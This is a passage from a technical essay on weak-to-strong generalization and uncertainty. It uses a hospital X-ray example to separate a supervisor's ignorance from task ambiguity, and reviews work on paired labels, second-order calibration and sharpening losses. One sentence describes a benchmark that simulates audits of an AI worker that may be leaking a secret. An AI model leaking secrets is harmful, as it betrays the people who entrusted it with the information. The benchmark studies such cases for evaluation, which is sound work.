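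Nobody can compute this average directly, so Xu and colleagues used the combined teachers from their experiment as a stand-in. Students of the combined teachers did better than students of a single teacher, but the difference was smaller for larger students in both the GPT-2 and Qwen model families. That fits the idea that a large student moves towards the average teacher even when it learns from only one.

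Averaging teachers doesn't explain why larger students also had less bias. The reduction probably came from what the students learned in pretraining, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would have to include this knowledge.

### Whether the gain survives scale

One could argue that all of these gains are temporary, because the premises of the inheritance argument hold again once the student is strong enough and has enough labels. Burns and colleagues accept this for unlimited data, where they expect the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and gain nothing. On this view, students beat their supervisors because they have not yet learned to imitate them perfectly.

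Xu and colleagues prove something that seems to contradict this. Their teacher is a linear function of d input features, whose weights vary randomly from one teacher to another with variance B. The student is a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer, and it learns from n labelled examples, where n is less than d. As the student becomes far larger than the teacher, ε goes to zero but the misfit does not:

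$$\mathbb{E}[(s-q)^2] \to B\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right)$$

With half as many examples as features, even an infinitely large student keeps a gain of B/2.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different limits. Xu and colleagues let the student grow while the data remain too scarce to determine the teacher. As n approaches d, their gain goes to zero, as expected from the argument for imitation.

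The theorem also assumes that the teacher is almost all noise. The squares of the *average* teacher's weights have a bounded sum however large d becomes, while the random part of the weights grows with d. In this limit, a model that output zero for every input would gain the whole of B, which is more than the trained student gains. The student does well because scarce data keep it from learning most of the noise. A student can beat a noisy supervisor this way, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it to beat one that is consistently ignorant.

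Charikar and colleagues' result is a better challenge to the argument for imitation, because more data never removes the misfit between the student and its labels as long as the labels lie outside the set of functions the student can represent. The disagreement is then about whether stronger models become more or less able to represent their supervisors' mistakes.

The experimental results are mixed. In the OpenAI tests, larger students copied fewer errors. They also recovered more of the gap on language tasks, but in chess, larger students of a given supervisor recovered less of it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, longer training made students match their supervisors more closely and become less accurate. I expect students to end up imitating their supervisors, errors included, if labels are plentiful and training is long enough, but developers control both and can stop training early.

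Human supervisors may also be easier to imitate than small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have learned in detail how people behave, but their own students may never have learned which mistakes a small model makes. A student that has already learned which mistakes a tired radiologist makes needs few examples to start predicting them. If human supervisors are easier to imitate, experiments with model supervisors make it look easier than it is for a student to do better than its labels.

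### What a gain in accuracy shows

A student that beats its supervisor has corrected some errors, but the hospital wants something more specific. It wants the student to drop the supervisor's ignorance in group B and keep the uncertainty in group A. Most of this research wasn't designed to test that:

| Work | What counts as the truth | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | One right answer per input | Mainly accuracy |
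| Lang and colleagues | One right answer per input | Classification error |
| Yuan and colleagues | One right answer per input | Accuracy |
| Charikar and colleagues | A number, which could be p* | Squared error |
| *Accuracy Is Not Value* | The average outcome for an input, which could be p* | Squared error |
| Xu and colleagues | In theory, possibly a distribution; in the experiments, one right answer | Cross-entropy and accuracy |

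If every input has one right answer, the task has no ambiguity, so all the spread in the labels comes from the supervisor's failings and a student that removes it can only improve. The theories that allow a numerical target cover ambiguous inputs, and they score the student's actual predictions. But they guarantee only a smaller total error, so the hospital can't use them to find where the remaining error is.

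Accuracy tells it even less. All but the first of these four students have the highest accuracy that anyone could get from the scans:

| Student | Group A | Clear yes | Clear no | Accuracy | Loss on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.673 |
| Barely corrects them | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 80% | 0.619 |
| Is sure of everything | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.929 |
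| Gives the true probabilities | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.337 |

By the OpenAI measure, each of the last three students recovers the whole gap. But for the student that barely corrects the labels, the squared distance from the truth is still 78% of the supervisor's. The student that is certain of every answer has removed both the supervisor's ignorance and the task's ambiguity from its predictions, and its loss is higher than if it had copied the labels.

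A student can also improve without any change in its accuracy. If it raises its probability of yes to 1 on every clear yes and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.51 on every clear no, its top answers don't change and its accuracy stays at 60%, but its loss on real outcomes falls from 0.673 to 0.479.

Some evidence suggests that students can become more accurate without giving better probabilities. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues on pairs of chatbot replies, students became more accurate as their supervisors got larger, but their calibration error fell at first and then rose. For a given supervisor, larger students also tended to have larger calibration errors.

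Adding a calibration test to the accuracy test would catch the student that gives a confident answer on every scan. It would be less useful for detecting ignorance copied from the supervisor, because the student that copies 0.6 onto every scan is perfectly calibrated. To check whether a student is uncertain about the right scans, the hospital would already have to know which of the supervisor's 0.6s belonged to group A.

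## How to tell ambiguity from ignorance

Two labels per scan can separate the two groups of X-rays, provided that both are independent draws from that scan's p*. One label per scan isn't enough, because about 60% of the patients in each group need a cast. In group A, each label is yes with probability 0.6, whatever the other one is. In group B, the scan determines the answer, so the second label always matches the first.

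| Paired labels | Group A | Group B | All 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 36% | 60% | 48% |
| One yes, one no | 48% | 0% | 24% |
| Both no | 16% | 40% | 28% |

For any scan, the chance that the two labels differ is 2p*(1 − p*), which is twice the task ambiguity. So the average ambiguity in a pile of scans is half the pile's disagreement rate, and the rest of the label's spread is ignorance. Across all 1,000 scans, the disagreement rate and the spread are both 0.24, so the ambiguity is 0.24 / 2 = 0.12 and the ignorance is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. These are the values from the variance decomposition, but the hospital can now calculate them without knowing p* for any scan.

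It doesn't need many pairs either. If a pile came entirely from group A, the chance of ten pairs all agreeing would be about 0.1%. For the mixed pile, 100 pairs would be enough to estimate the ambiguity with a typical error of about 0.02.

Pairs are less informative about individual scans. Disagreement proves that a scan is ambiguous, but agreement proves little. On average, 760 of the 1,000 pairs agree, and 260 of those are from group A.

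### Where the second label comes from

Most of the obvious ways to get a second label don't give an independent draw from p*:

| Source of the two labels | Disagreement in group A | Disagreement in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from p* | 48% | 0% |
| Two draws from the supervisor's 0.6 | 48% | 48% |
| Two doctors who can't read the scans and guess yes 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| Two experts who tick the likelier answer | 0% | 0% |
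| One patient's outcome, recorded twice | 0% | 0% |

Drawing twice from the supervisor's 0.6 can't separate ambiguity from ignorance, though it is the easiest option, especially if the supervisor is a model that can answer thousands of times. The draws depend only on the supervisor's probability, which is the same in both groups. Half the disagreement rate is 0.24, the entire spread of the label, which leaves nothing to attribute to ignorance. The same would happen with any supervisor, however ignorant, and any number of draws.

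Ahdritz and colleagues suggest distillation as a setting where many labels per input are easy to get, because developers can query the teacher as often as they like. This works for finding out what the student has not yet learned about the *teacher*. It treats the teacher's probabilities as p*, so any ignorance behind them counts as ambiguity.

They also describe the second label as another doctor's independent opinion. But if two doctors always chose the likelier answer, they would agree on every ambiguous scan, and the calculation would count all of the label's spread as ignorance.

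Health outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that each patient has only one. They argue that no method can get around this when a predictor can't tell its inputs apart. A real second draw would have to come from another patient with exactly the same scan. Pairs are easier to find in other tasks. If two people type the same question about a film's release date, a researcher can ask each of them which country they had in mind.

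### Training a predictor on pairs

The hospital's calculation gives one number for a whole pile. A predictor can instead learn to report its own ignorance for each input. Johnson and colleagues call a predictor second-order calibrated if it reports two things correctly for each set of inputs that it treats alike. One is the average of p* over the set, as in ordinary calibration, and the other is the variance of p*. (With more than two possible answers, the variance becomes a table of covariances.)

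No dataset contains the variance of p*, so it isn't obvious how to train such a predictor. Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor calibrated in the ordinary sense about pairs of independent labels yields a second-order calibrated predictor of single labels, and that each second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one such pair predictor. Developers can therefore train with the usual cross-entropy loss on data that has two labels for each input.

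Johnson and colleagues explain the method with a student who peeks at someone else's answer. An expert who already knows the true probabilities gains nothing by peeking, but an ignorant student does. Let q(yes) be the predicted probability that one label is yes, and q(yes | yes) the predicted probability after the model has seen that the other label is yes. The "cheating" variance is

$$V = q(\text{yes})\,\bigl[\,q(\text{yes}\mid\text{yes}) - q(\text{yes})\,\bigr]$$

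Multiplying out the bracket shows why this measures ignorance. The first product is the predicted chance that both labels are yes. For a calibrated predictor, this is the average of p*² over the inputs it can't distinguish. Subtracting q(yes)² leaves Var(p* | Φ).

For a predictor that can identify the group a scan belongs to, a yes on one label in group A doesn't change the prediction for the other, so V = 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0. In group B, a yes on one label means the other is certain to be yes, so V = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. A predictor that can't tell any of the 1,000 scans apart should raise its prediction to 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8 after one yes, so V = 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.12.

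Although the model can supply both answers itself, this differs from resampling, where it draws the second answer without access to the first. Here it uses the first answer as evidence about the input, and it has learned from real pairs how strong that evidence is.

If the predictor is calibrated on pairs, a small V guarantees that most of its probabilities are close to the true ones. For any β between 0 and 1, the chance that its probability is off by √(V/β) or more is at most β. With V = 0.0005, at least 95% of its predictions are within 0.1 of the true probability. With V = 0.12, the bound at the same 95% level is larger than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

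Johnson and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10H photographs, using labels from two randomly chosen annotators per image. They compared it with an ensemble of eight separately trained networks, whose disagreement researchers often use to measure ignorance. In a harder version of the task, they made the labels more random by adding categories, and they scrambled the central pixels. The table compares each method's reported variance with the actual squared distance between its predictions and the annotators' vote shares, summed over the categories.

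| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, treating all spread as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance stayed the same. Its networks had similar designs and the same training data, so they tended to miss the same things, and their disagreement doesn't include what they all missed. The pair-trained network in the table was as accurate as the ensemble, and its estimates of its own error were nearly right both times. (It was the better of two pair-trained networks, though the other was also much closer than the ensemble.)

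The method also works on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests about the digits of π, each paired with two true statements such as "That's an even number". For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, it gave a low probability to a reply spelling out "seven", but more than ten times that probability after it was shown that reply once. Dividing the first probability by the second gave 0.094, close to the one-in-ten chance that an unknown digit is a 7. For "That's an even number", the ratio was 0.53. The division removes the effect of having many acceptable ways to reply, which is the ambiguity in this task. But the ratios weren't always sensible, and a few malformed replies had ratios of about 10,000.

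Another experiment by Johnson and colleagues shows that the outcome depends on what the two labels have in common. A model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts, who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the experts' routes would look random to an ordinary imitator, so it would cross at random. Johnson and colleagues gave each example two expert routes with the patch in the same place. One route then helped predict the other when the patch was hidden, so the model could detect its ignorance and take a safe path around the lake.

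If the two routes had come from different lakes, the same variation would have counted as ambiguity. The hospital has the same choice. Two labels that share only the scan measure ambiguity given the scan. If both labels were reports on the same patient, the missing information about the bone would count as ignorance, which is wrong for a student that only ever receives the scan.

### Three or more labels

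Two labels per scan give the mean and variance of p* but not the rest of its distribution. Suppose half of the hospital's 1,000 scans have a p* of 0.6 and the rest are clear. In another pile, half the scans have a p* of 0.946 and half have 0.254, so none are clear. Both piles have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.12, so two labels on the same scan agree equally often in each. But with three labels per scan, all three would be yes 40.8% of the time in the hospital's pile and 43.2% in the other.

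In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition*, from December 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to k independent labels per input, which they call a k-snapshot. A predictor that is calibrated on k-snapshots gives the first k moments of p*, meaning the averages of p*, p*² and so on up to the kth power. As k grows, it approaches higher-order calibration, in which the predictor reports the full distribution of p* over the inputs that it treats alike. If its error on snapshots is ε and there are m possible answers, its error on that distribution is at most

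$$\varepsilon + \frac{m}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

For a yes/no question with 100 labels per input, the second term is 0.1. Their distance measure adds the changes in the probabilities of yes and no, so this is a shift of 0.05 in the probability of yes. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take 10,000 labels per input.

The hospital needs much less if it only wants to split the uncertainty. Two labels are enough if it measures uncertainty by variance, because p*(1 − p*) contains no power of p* higher than the square. Entropy requires more labels because it contains a logarithm, which only a longer polynomial can approximate closely.

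Their simplest method doesn't require retraining. Developers sort inputs into bins by an ordinary model's prediction, collect snapshots in each bin, and report the distribution of vote shares there. For a yes/no question with two labels, their guarantee requires about 1,000 inputs per bin to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible answers grows. Ten votes over ten categories can fall in 92,378 ways, and the required number of inputs increases in proportion to that number.

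They tried this on CIFAR-10H anyway, using 100 bins, with half the images for calibration and half for testing. Estimates of ambiguity improved as the snapshots grew, and going beyond two labels gave a significant gain. The images the method classed as mostly ignorance showed objects from unusual angles or in tight crops, but people found them easy to identify. Those it classed as mostly ambiguity were generally poor pictures, though a few seemed clear, including one of a cat in someone's arms.

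The researchers suggest that the model found ambiguity that isn't obvious to the eye. A simpler explanation is that some annotators answered carelessly, and the method would count their careless answers as ambiguity in the image.

### How much paired data the check needs

A developer may also want to check the variance that an existing predictor reports. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, ask how many pairs this takes for yes/no questions. Without some restriction on the problem, more data need not help in the worst case. They therefore add a little random noise to the predictor's reported mean and variance, and measure the calibration of this noisy version. With n pairs, their estimate of its calibration error is typically off by at most

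$$C\,\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where C depends on the amount of noise. They also prove that no method can beat 1/√n by more than a constant factor. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes roughly four times as many pairs, much as in an ordinary calibration audit. Paired labels are harder to collect, but the check doesn't need vastly more of them.

Pairs can also correct a bad estimate. In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 examples. The variance among its predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance. After they used 20,000 pairs to learn a correction, the correlation rose to 0.74.

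In another of their simulations, a clinic has borderline patients who all have a predicted probability near 0.5, and it can refer them to a specialist panel at a cost of 0.06 each. If a patient's true probability is 0.5, the panel adds nothing and the clinic loses 0.06, but if it is 0.12 or 0.88, the referral is worth about 0.23 after costs. Rules based on the mean prediction alone treated every patient as a 0.5 and referred almost nobody. When the clinic also used a corrected variance, it did nearly as well as if it had known each patient's group.

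### Using a better-informed reference

Without paired labels, the hospital could ask a better radiologist to sort the scans that the supervisor labelled 0.6 into piles. If every patient in one pile needs a cast and nobody in another does, the supervisor was missing something. This test needs only one outcome per scan. But if 60% of the patients in every pile need a cast, the supervisor may still have missed something, because the radiologist may have sorted by the wrong features.

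A calibrated reference that sees everything the supervisor sees, and more, can therefore only give a lower limit on ignorance. Suppose the radiologist can read half the scans in group B and would also label the other half 0.6. The variance of the radiologist's labels is then 0.06, half of the true value. The radiologist would call 750 scans ambiguous, and a third of those would be clear to someone better. (A reference that is overconfident makes the opposite mistake, because it is certain about scans that really are ambiguous.)

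Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use a larger language model as the reference for a smaller one. A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. When the small model is uncertain, the researchers class its uncertainty as epistemic if the large model is confident and as "aleatoric-like" if the large model is also uncertain.

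They then tested whether the small model's activations contain this information. They used Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters for the small model and 30 or 65 billion for the large one. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, because a large model that had memorised the articles would have been confident for the wrong reason. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits and the large model's was either close to zero or in the same range. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the small model's activations on these tokens whether the large model would be confident.

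They scored the probe by how often it ranks a random token from one class above a random token from the other, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.93 to 0.94, while a cutoff on the small model's entropy scored 0.54. Without retraining, the probe scored about 0.8 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. These tests left out the difficult cases in the middle. When they included those cases, accuracy with the largest reference model fell from about 85% to about 75%.

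A model can have some information about whether an answer exists without being able to give it, much as a person can know that digit 5,641 of π is fixed without knowing what it is. A supervisor with this information could label both groups of scans 0.6 and still flag the ones an expert could read.

The researchers acknowledge that their large models also have gaps in their knowledge, so some of the labels are wrong. A fact that neither model has learned is labeled aleatoric-like, and the probe learns to classify it that way. The probe predicts how confident a particular larger model would be, which isn't quite the same as whether the question has an answer.

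One can avoid this by building a task whose true probabilities are known. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this for text in *ProbabilityBench*. They simulate peer reviews, company defaults and audits of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret, then write memos that leave out some of the facts that decide the outcome. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing. Given that memo, the exact probability of default is 0.123. Since p* is known for every memo, one can compute the KL divergence of a model's prediction from p*, which equals the model's avoidable loss and excludes the loss due to ambiguity.

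Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, usually showing them 25 memos with their outcomes before each prediction. More examples improved the probabilities given by one model, Jev, on peer review and company defaults but barely helped on the leak audits, which is another case where ignorance remained despite more data. The benchmark can be used to test a method for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't give the true probabilities for a real scan.

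### Repeating a candidate answer

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't need a larger model when it is used. They prompt the small model with the text followed by one of the model's likely next tokens, a document separator, and the text again. If the model lacks a fact, it should tend to copy the answer given in the prompt. If many continuations are acceptable, one example shouldn't change its prediction much. They repeat this for several candidate tokens and record the lowest entropy among the resulting predictions.

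This resembles the cheating test, but nobody trained these models specifically on pairs of independent answers, so they may not copy by the right amount. The results were modest. The test scored 0.68 to 0.71 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, versus 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy alone. It scored 0.61 with a 30-billion-parameter model and about 0.54 with the Pythia models, which is little better than guessing. The score also depended on the marker between documents, and fell to 0.56 without one.

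A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why the method works. The researchers trained a small model on made-up questions with one-bit answers. Some questions had a fixed answer, and others got a new random answer every time. The model learned to copy an answer from its prompt, even a wrong one, but only for questions with fixed answers. During training, the same question sometimes appeared twice in one prompt, so the model had in effect seen paired labels. Ordinary text may provide something similar, since many documents state the same fact. A supervisor that has seen only one outcome per scan has had no such pairs to learn from.

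### Tests on ambiguous questions

Many measures of a language model's uncertainty are based on how much its answers vary, but *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that ignorance and ambiguity both cause this variation. Such a measure can still do well on a test where each question has one right answer.

Researchers often choose such tests on purpose. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that its datasets contain little ambiguity and treats any that remains as negligible, though it notes that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. This assumption is reasonable for a study of what models know, but good results on such datasets don't show that a measure would work on the hospital's mixture of scans. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) cites a paper by Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues whose title states its conclusion, *The Illusion of Certainty: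 Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs Fails under Ambiguity*.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests a method meant to attribute uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. The test data are 500 elementary science questions and 2,002 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions with several valid answers. Written answers contain more information for this purpose than repeated yes/no labels. If one answer gives a film's American release date and another gives the British one, their content suggests that the question is ambiguous, which could not be seen from a count of disagreements.

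The paper warns that people's judgments of ambiguity are subjective, and that a question marked as ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model. A model that has seen only the American date in its training data might give that date every time. The question is still ambiguous by the definitions used here, and the model answers consistently because it doesn't know the other date. No measure based on the spread of its answers would detect this ignorance.

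### When everyone has the same blind spot

Now suppose that no person or machine available to the hospital can read the scans in group B. The true ignorance is still 0.12, because the scans contain the information even if no one has learned to use it.

| Test on the 1,000 scans | Estimated ignorance |
|---|---|
| Draw repeatedly from one supervisor | 0 |
| Compare an ensemble of supervisors that all give 0.6 | 0 |
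| Ask a larger model that also gives 0.6 | 0 |
| Collect independent pairs from p* | 0.12 |

Only the pairs still work, because their labels come from the facts rather than from anyone's reading of the scan. The repeated-answer test could also work if the model had learned from another source that scans like these have definite answers, but the model would still need to have learned how much to trust a repeated answer.

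Since each patient has only one outcome, the hospital might pair patients with similar scans. This works only if whoever does the matching notices the features that matter. If the supervisor pairs scans that look alike to it, it will often match a clear yes in group B with a clear no. The paired outcomes will then differ about 48% of the time, as in group A, and the estimate of ignorance will go back to zero.

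Better matching reduces this error but may not remove it. Nearest-neighbour methods compare the labels of similar inputs to estimate the lowest error rate anyone could achieve on a task. Dai and colleagues checked these estimates against the exact answer on the simulated peer reviews and company defaults. The estimates were often too high even with 4,000 examples, which means the methods still counted some differences between memos as ambiguity within a single memo.

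## Sharpening uncertain labels

A hospital that can't tell which of its 0.6 labels reflect the supervisor's ignorance might decide that 0.6 is too cautious and train the student to be more confident than the supervisor. This is called sharpening, and it moves the student's probabilities away from 50/50. Researchers have tried three main ways to do this: training on the supervisor's top answer, adding a "confidence loss", and reversing the cross-entropy. Only the confidence loss takes into account the student's own prediction for the scan.

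### Training on the top answer

The simplest way to sharpen a label is to keep only its top answer. This fails with the X-ray supervisor because all of its labels become "yes".

Top-answer training works better with the radiologist who ticks the wrong box 20% of the time in group B, whose labels there average 0.8 for a clear yes and 0.2 for a clear no. Taking the top answer turns those averages into 1 and 0, which are the correct labels. The method can therefore correct labels that favor the right answer with too little confidence.

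Burns and colleagues compared two kinds of mistake in an experiment with science questions. Their supervisors received only some of the features a language model had extracted from each question, while their students received all of them, so a student could copy its supervisor exactly. Students trained on the supervisors' top answers were hardly more accurate than those answers. When the researchers replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose mistakes were random, the students became much more accurate than their labels. The X-ray supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy, like those of the supervisors in this experiment.

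They also tried keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, between 5% and 20% of the examples in each class. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were. This selection would be impossible in the hospital, because every label is 0.6.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own top answer. Let ŝ be 1 if the student's current probability of yes is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The student then trains towards the target

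$$(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

where α is the weight on its own answer. Take equal weights (α = 0.5), a threshold of one half, and a label of 0.6. If the student leans yes, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If it leans no, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.3.

Each target is on the same side of the threshold as the student's starting prediction, so the student can settle at either one. Under plain training it could settle only at 0.6. With equal weights, the target for a student that predicts no is half the label. That is below 0.5 unless the label is 1, so the student can keep its original answer under almost any label.

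How strongly the student leans doesn't matter, though. A student that gives a clear no a probability of 0.01 will move up to 0.3, and one that gives it 0.45 will move down to 0.3. In group A, a student that correctly predicts 0.6 will move up to 0.8.

Burns and colleagues used a more complicated version. They raised α from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. When α is 0.75, the two targets for a 0.6 label are 0.9 and 0.15.

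They also set the threshold separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. This protects the student early in training, when it is mostly copying. Suppose copying has pulled the clear yes scans down to 0.65 and the clear no scans up to 0.55. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would count both groups as yes, and the student would lose the distinction between them. A threshold between the two groups still separates them.

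Half was the right share for their language datasets, which they had balanced between yes and no. For unbalanced data, they recommend calculating the share from the supervisor's predictions. In the hospital that would be 60%, so 600 scans must count as yes. Only 300 scans are a clear yes, so another 300 must come from group A, and the remaining 200 in that group count as no. The student has no good reason to rank any group A scan above another, so accidental differences decide which ones count as yes, and training then reinforces those differences. With equal weights, the student ends up giving 0.8 to 300 of the group A scans and 0.3 to the other 200, although the true probability is 0.6 for all of them. Its accuracy is 76%, compared with 80% for a fixed threshold.

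On the language tasks, the confidence loss worked very well for large students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse than with plain training.

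The gain mostly disappeared when the researchers made the supervisor easy to copy. They added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and asked the student for its view. On average, plain training then recovered 0.2% of the gap and the confidence loss recovered 4.6%, compared with roughly 20% and 80% on the original tasks. These averages are a bad sign for the hospital, although the confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

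*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) also uses a confidence loss, to reduce the risk of overfitting to wrong labels when training a student model on 700,000 pairs of videos. But viewers may reasonably disagree about two videos of similar quality, and the loss would make the student more confident about those pairs too.

### Reverse cross-entropy

Plain cross-entropy multiplies the label's probabilities by the logarithms of the student's. Reverse cross-entropy exchanges the two:

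$$R(q,s) = -\sum_c s_c \ln q_c$$

For a yes/no question, with q and s as the probabilities of yes, this becomes

$$R = -\ln(1-q) - s\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The label is fixed, so the loss is linear in s. For a label of 0.6, the loss is 0.916 − 0.405s. It is 0.673 if the student copies the label and reaches its minimum, 0.511, if the student is certain of yes. A flexible student therefore moves towards 1 for any label above 0.5 and towards 0 for any label below it, just as in top-answer training. The supervisor's confidence affects only the steepness of the slope, which is about five times as great for a label of 0.9 as for 0.6, so confident labels count for more when the student can't fit them all.

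In practice, training adjusts the score behind the prediction. With reverse cross-entropy and a label of 0.6, the gradient raising that score has size 0.405 × s(1 − s), where s is the student's prediction. This is largest at s = 0.5. It is 0.097 for a scan in group A at 0.6, but only 0.004 for a clear no that the student puts at 0.01. If each scan's score moved independently, the ambiguous scans would reach about 0.99 before the clear no scans rose to 0.5. If training stops early, the student may still answer correctly in group B, but it will have lost its correct uncertainty in group A.

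Reverse KL divergence sounds almost the same but has a different minimum. It equals reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's prediction:

$$D_{KL}(s \parallel q) = R(q,s) - H(s)$$

The extra term rewards the student for staying uncertain, and the two terms balance at s = q. A student that can produce any probability will therefore copy the 0.6, as it would under plain training.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, recommend the reverse losses because they are "mode-seeking", which means they make the student concentrate on the supervisor's most confident predictions. Their example is a target with two peaks and a student that can represent only one. Plain KL divergence spreads the student's peak over both, while reverse KL places it on one of them. But this depends on the student being too limited to fit the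 target, and any yes/no classifier can match a label of 0.6 by outputting 0.6.

A limited classifier behaves a little differently. Suppose it can't tell apart two inputs labelled 0.9 and 0.3, and has to give both the same probability. Plain KL divergence leads to the average, 0.6. Reverse KL divergence averages the log odds, which gives 0.66, and reverse cross-entropy gives 1. The paper reports that the reverse losses beat the plain ones in most of its experiments, but if the student can match every label, the gain from reverse KL divergence can't come from the loss alone.

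### Experiments with nearly uninformative labels

Xu and colleagues tested reverse cross-entropy on labels that they had deliberately made less confident. They moved every label q towards one half by the same factor:

$$q' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This α is unrelated to the weight in the confidence loss. At α = 0.001, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.5004 and a label of 0.3 becomes 0.4998. With plain cross-entropy, accuracy fell quickly as α decreased, but with reverse cross-entropy it remained high even at 0.001. Reverse cross-entropy was also much more robust than reverse KL divergence. One would expect this if reverse KL still trains the student to match a label close to 0.5.

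Shrinking every label by the same factor doesn't change any top answer or destroy any information, since anyone who knew the factor could recover the original labels exactly. The experiment therefore simulates a supervisor who knows the answers but reports them with very little confidence. That is a much milder problem than ignorance, where inputs with different answers get the same label. Shrinking the X-ray labels would turn every 0.6 into 0.5001, and reverse cross-entropy would still lead the student to answer yes for all 1,000 patients.

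Without shrinking, reverse cross-entropy had mixed results. Xu and colleagues compared five losses, including two that combine it with plain cross-entropy. Their "switched" loss (CACE in the paper) uses reverse cross-entropy for the least confident labels and plain cross-entropy for the rest. The "summed" loss adds the two together with fixed weights. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

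| Data, supervisor and student | Plain | Reverse | Confidence loss | Switched | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 95.65 | 96.08 | 95.70 |
| Helpful or harmless replies, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 67.73 | 69.20 | 68.65 |
| Product reviews, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-7B | 95.50 | 96.30 | 95.80 | 96.50 | 96.60 |
| ImageNet photographs, AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 61.70 | 44.67 | 61.69 | 61.70 | 61.72 |
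| ImageNet photographs, AlexNet to ViT-B/8 | 66.68 | 54.63 | 68.06 | 70.03 | 68.42 |

On the harmless replies, plain cross-entropy beat reverse cross-entropy for five of the six model pairs tested, and it beat the confidence loss for five of the six. On the second set of replies, it lost to both for all six pairs.

On ImageNet, reverse cross-entropy did much worse. The ResNet-50 student scored 44.67%, while AlexNet scored 56.6% in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. A student that copied AlexNet's top answers perfectly would therefore probably have done better. Slow training is a likely cause, because the gradient on each category's score is proportional to the student's current probability for that category, which starts at around 0.001 when there are 1,000 categories.

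One of the two combined losses came first, or tied for first, in every comparison. However, the paper reports the best result from four settings of the switched loss and five of the summed loss, but only one version each of plain and reverse cross-entropy. The switched loss's lead of 0.05 points in the first row is two of the 4,000 test examples, so it may well be due to this selection. Selection is less likely to explain the gain of about 3 points in the second row.

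The scores for the confidence loss may also understate how well the original version works. Xu and colleagues describe the warm-up in reverse, with the weight on the *supervisor's* label rising from 0. If they trained it that way, the student began by learning from its own guesses, which would have been almost arbitrary because its final layer started with random weights.

The switched loss makes a flexible student most certain about the cases where its supervisor was least certain. If a label of 0.55 counts as unconfident and one of 0.9 doesn't, the student's prediction will move towards 1 for the first and stay at 0.9 for the second.

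### What sharpening costs

In group A, 0.6 is the true probability, so any sharpening makes the prediction worse. The table shows the result of each method for the X-rays. The results for the confidence loss assume a fixed threshold of one half and a student that can already read the scans. Loss is the average cross-entropy on real outcomes.

| Training method | Group A | Clear yes | Clear no | Accuracy | Loss in group A | Loss on all scans |
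|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy or reverse KL | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Top answer or reverse cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | No upper limit | No upper limit |
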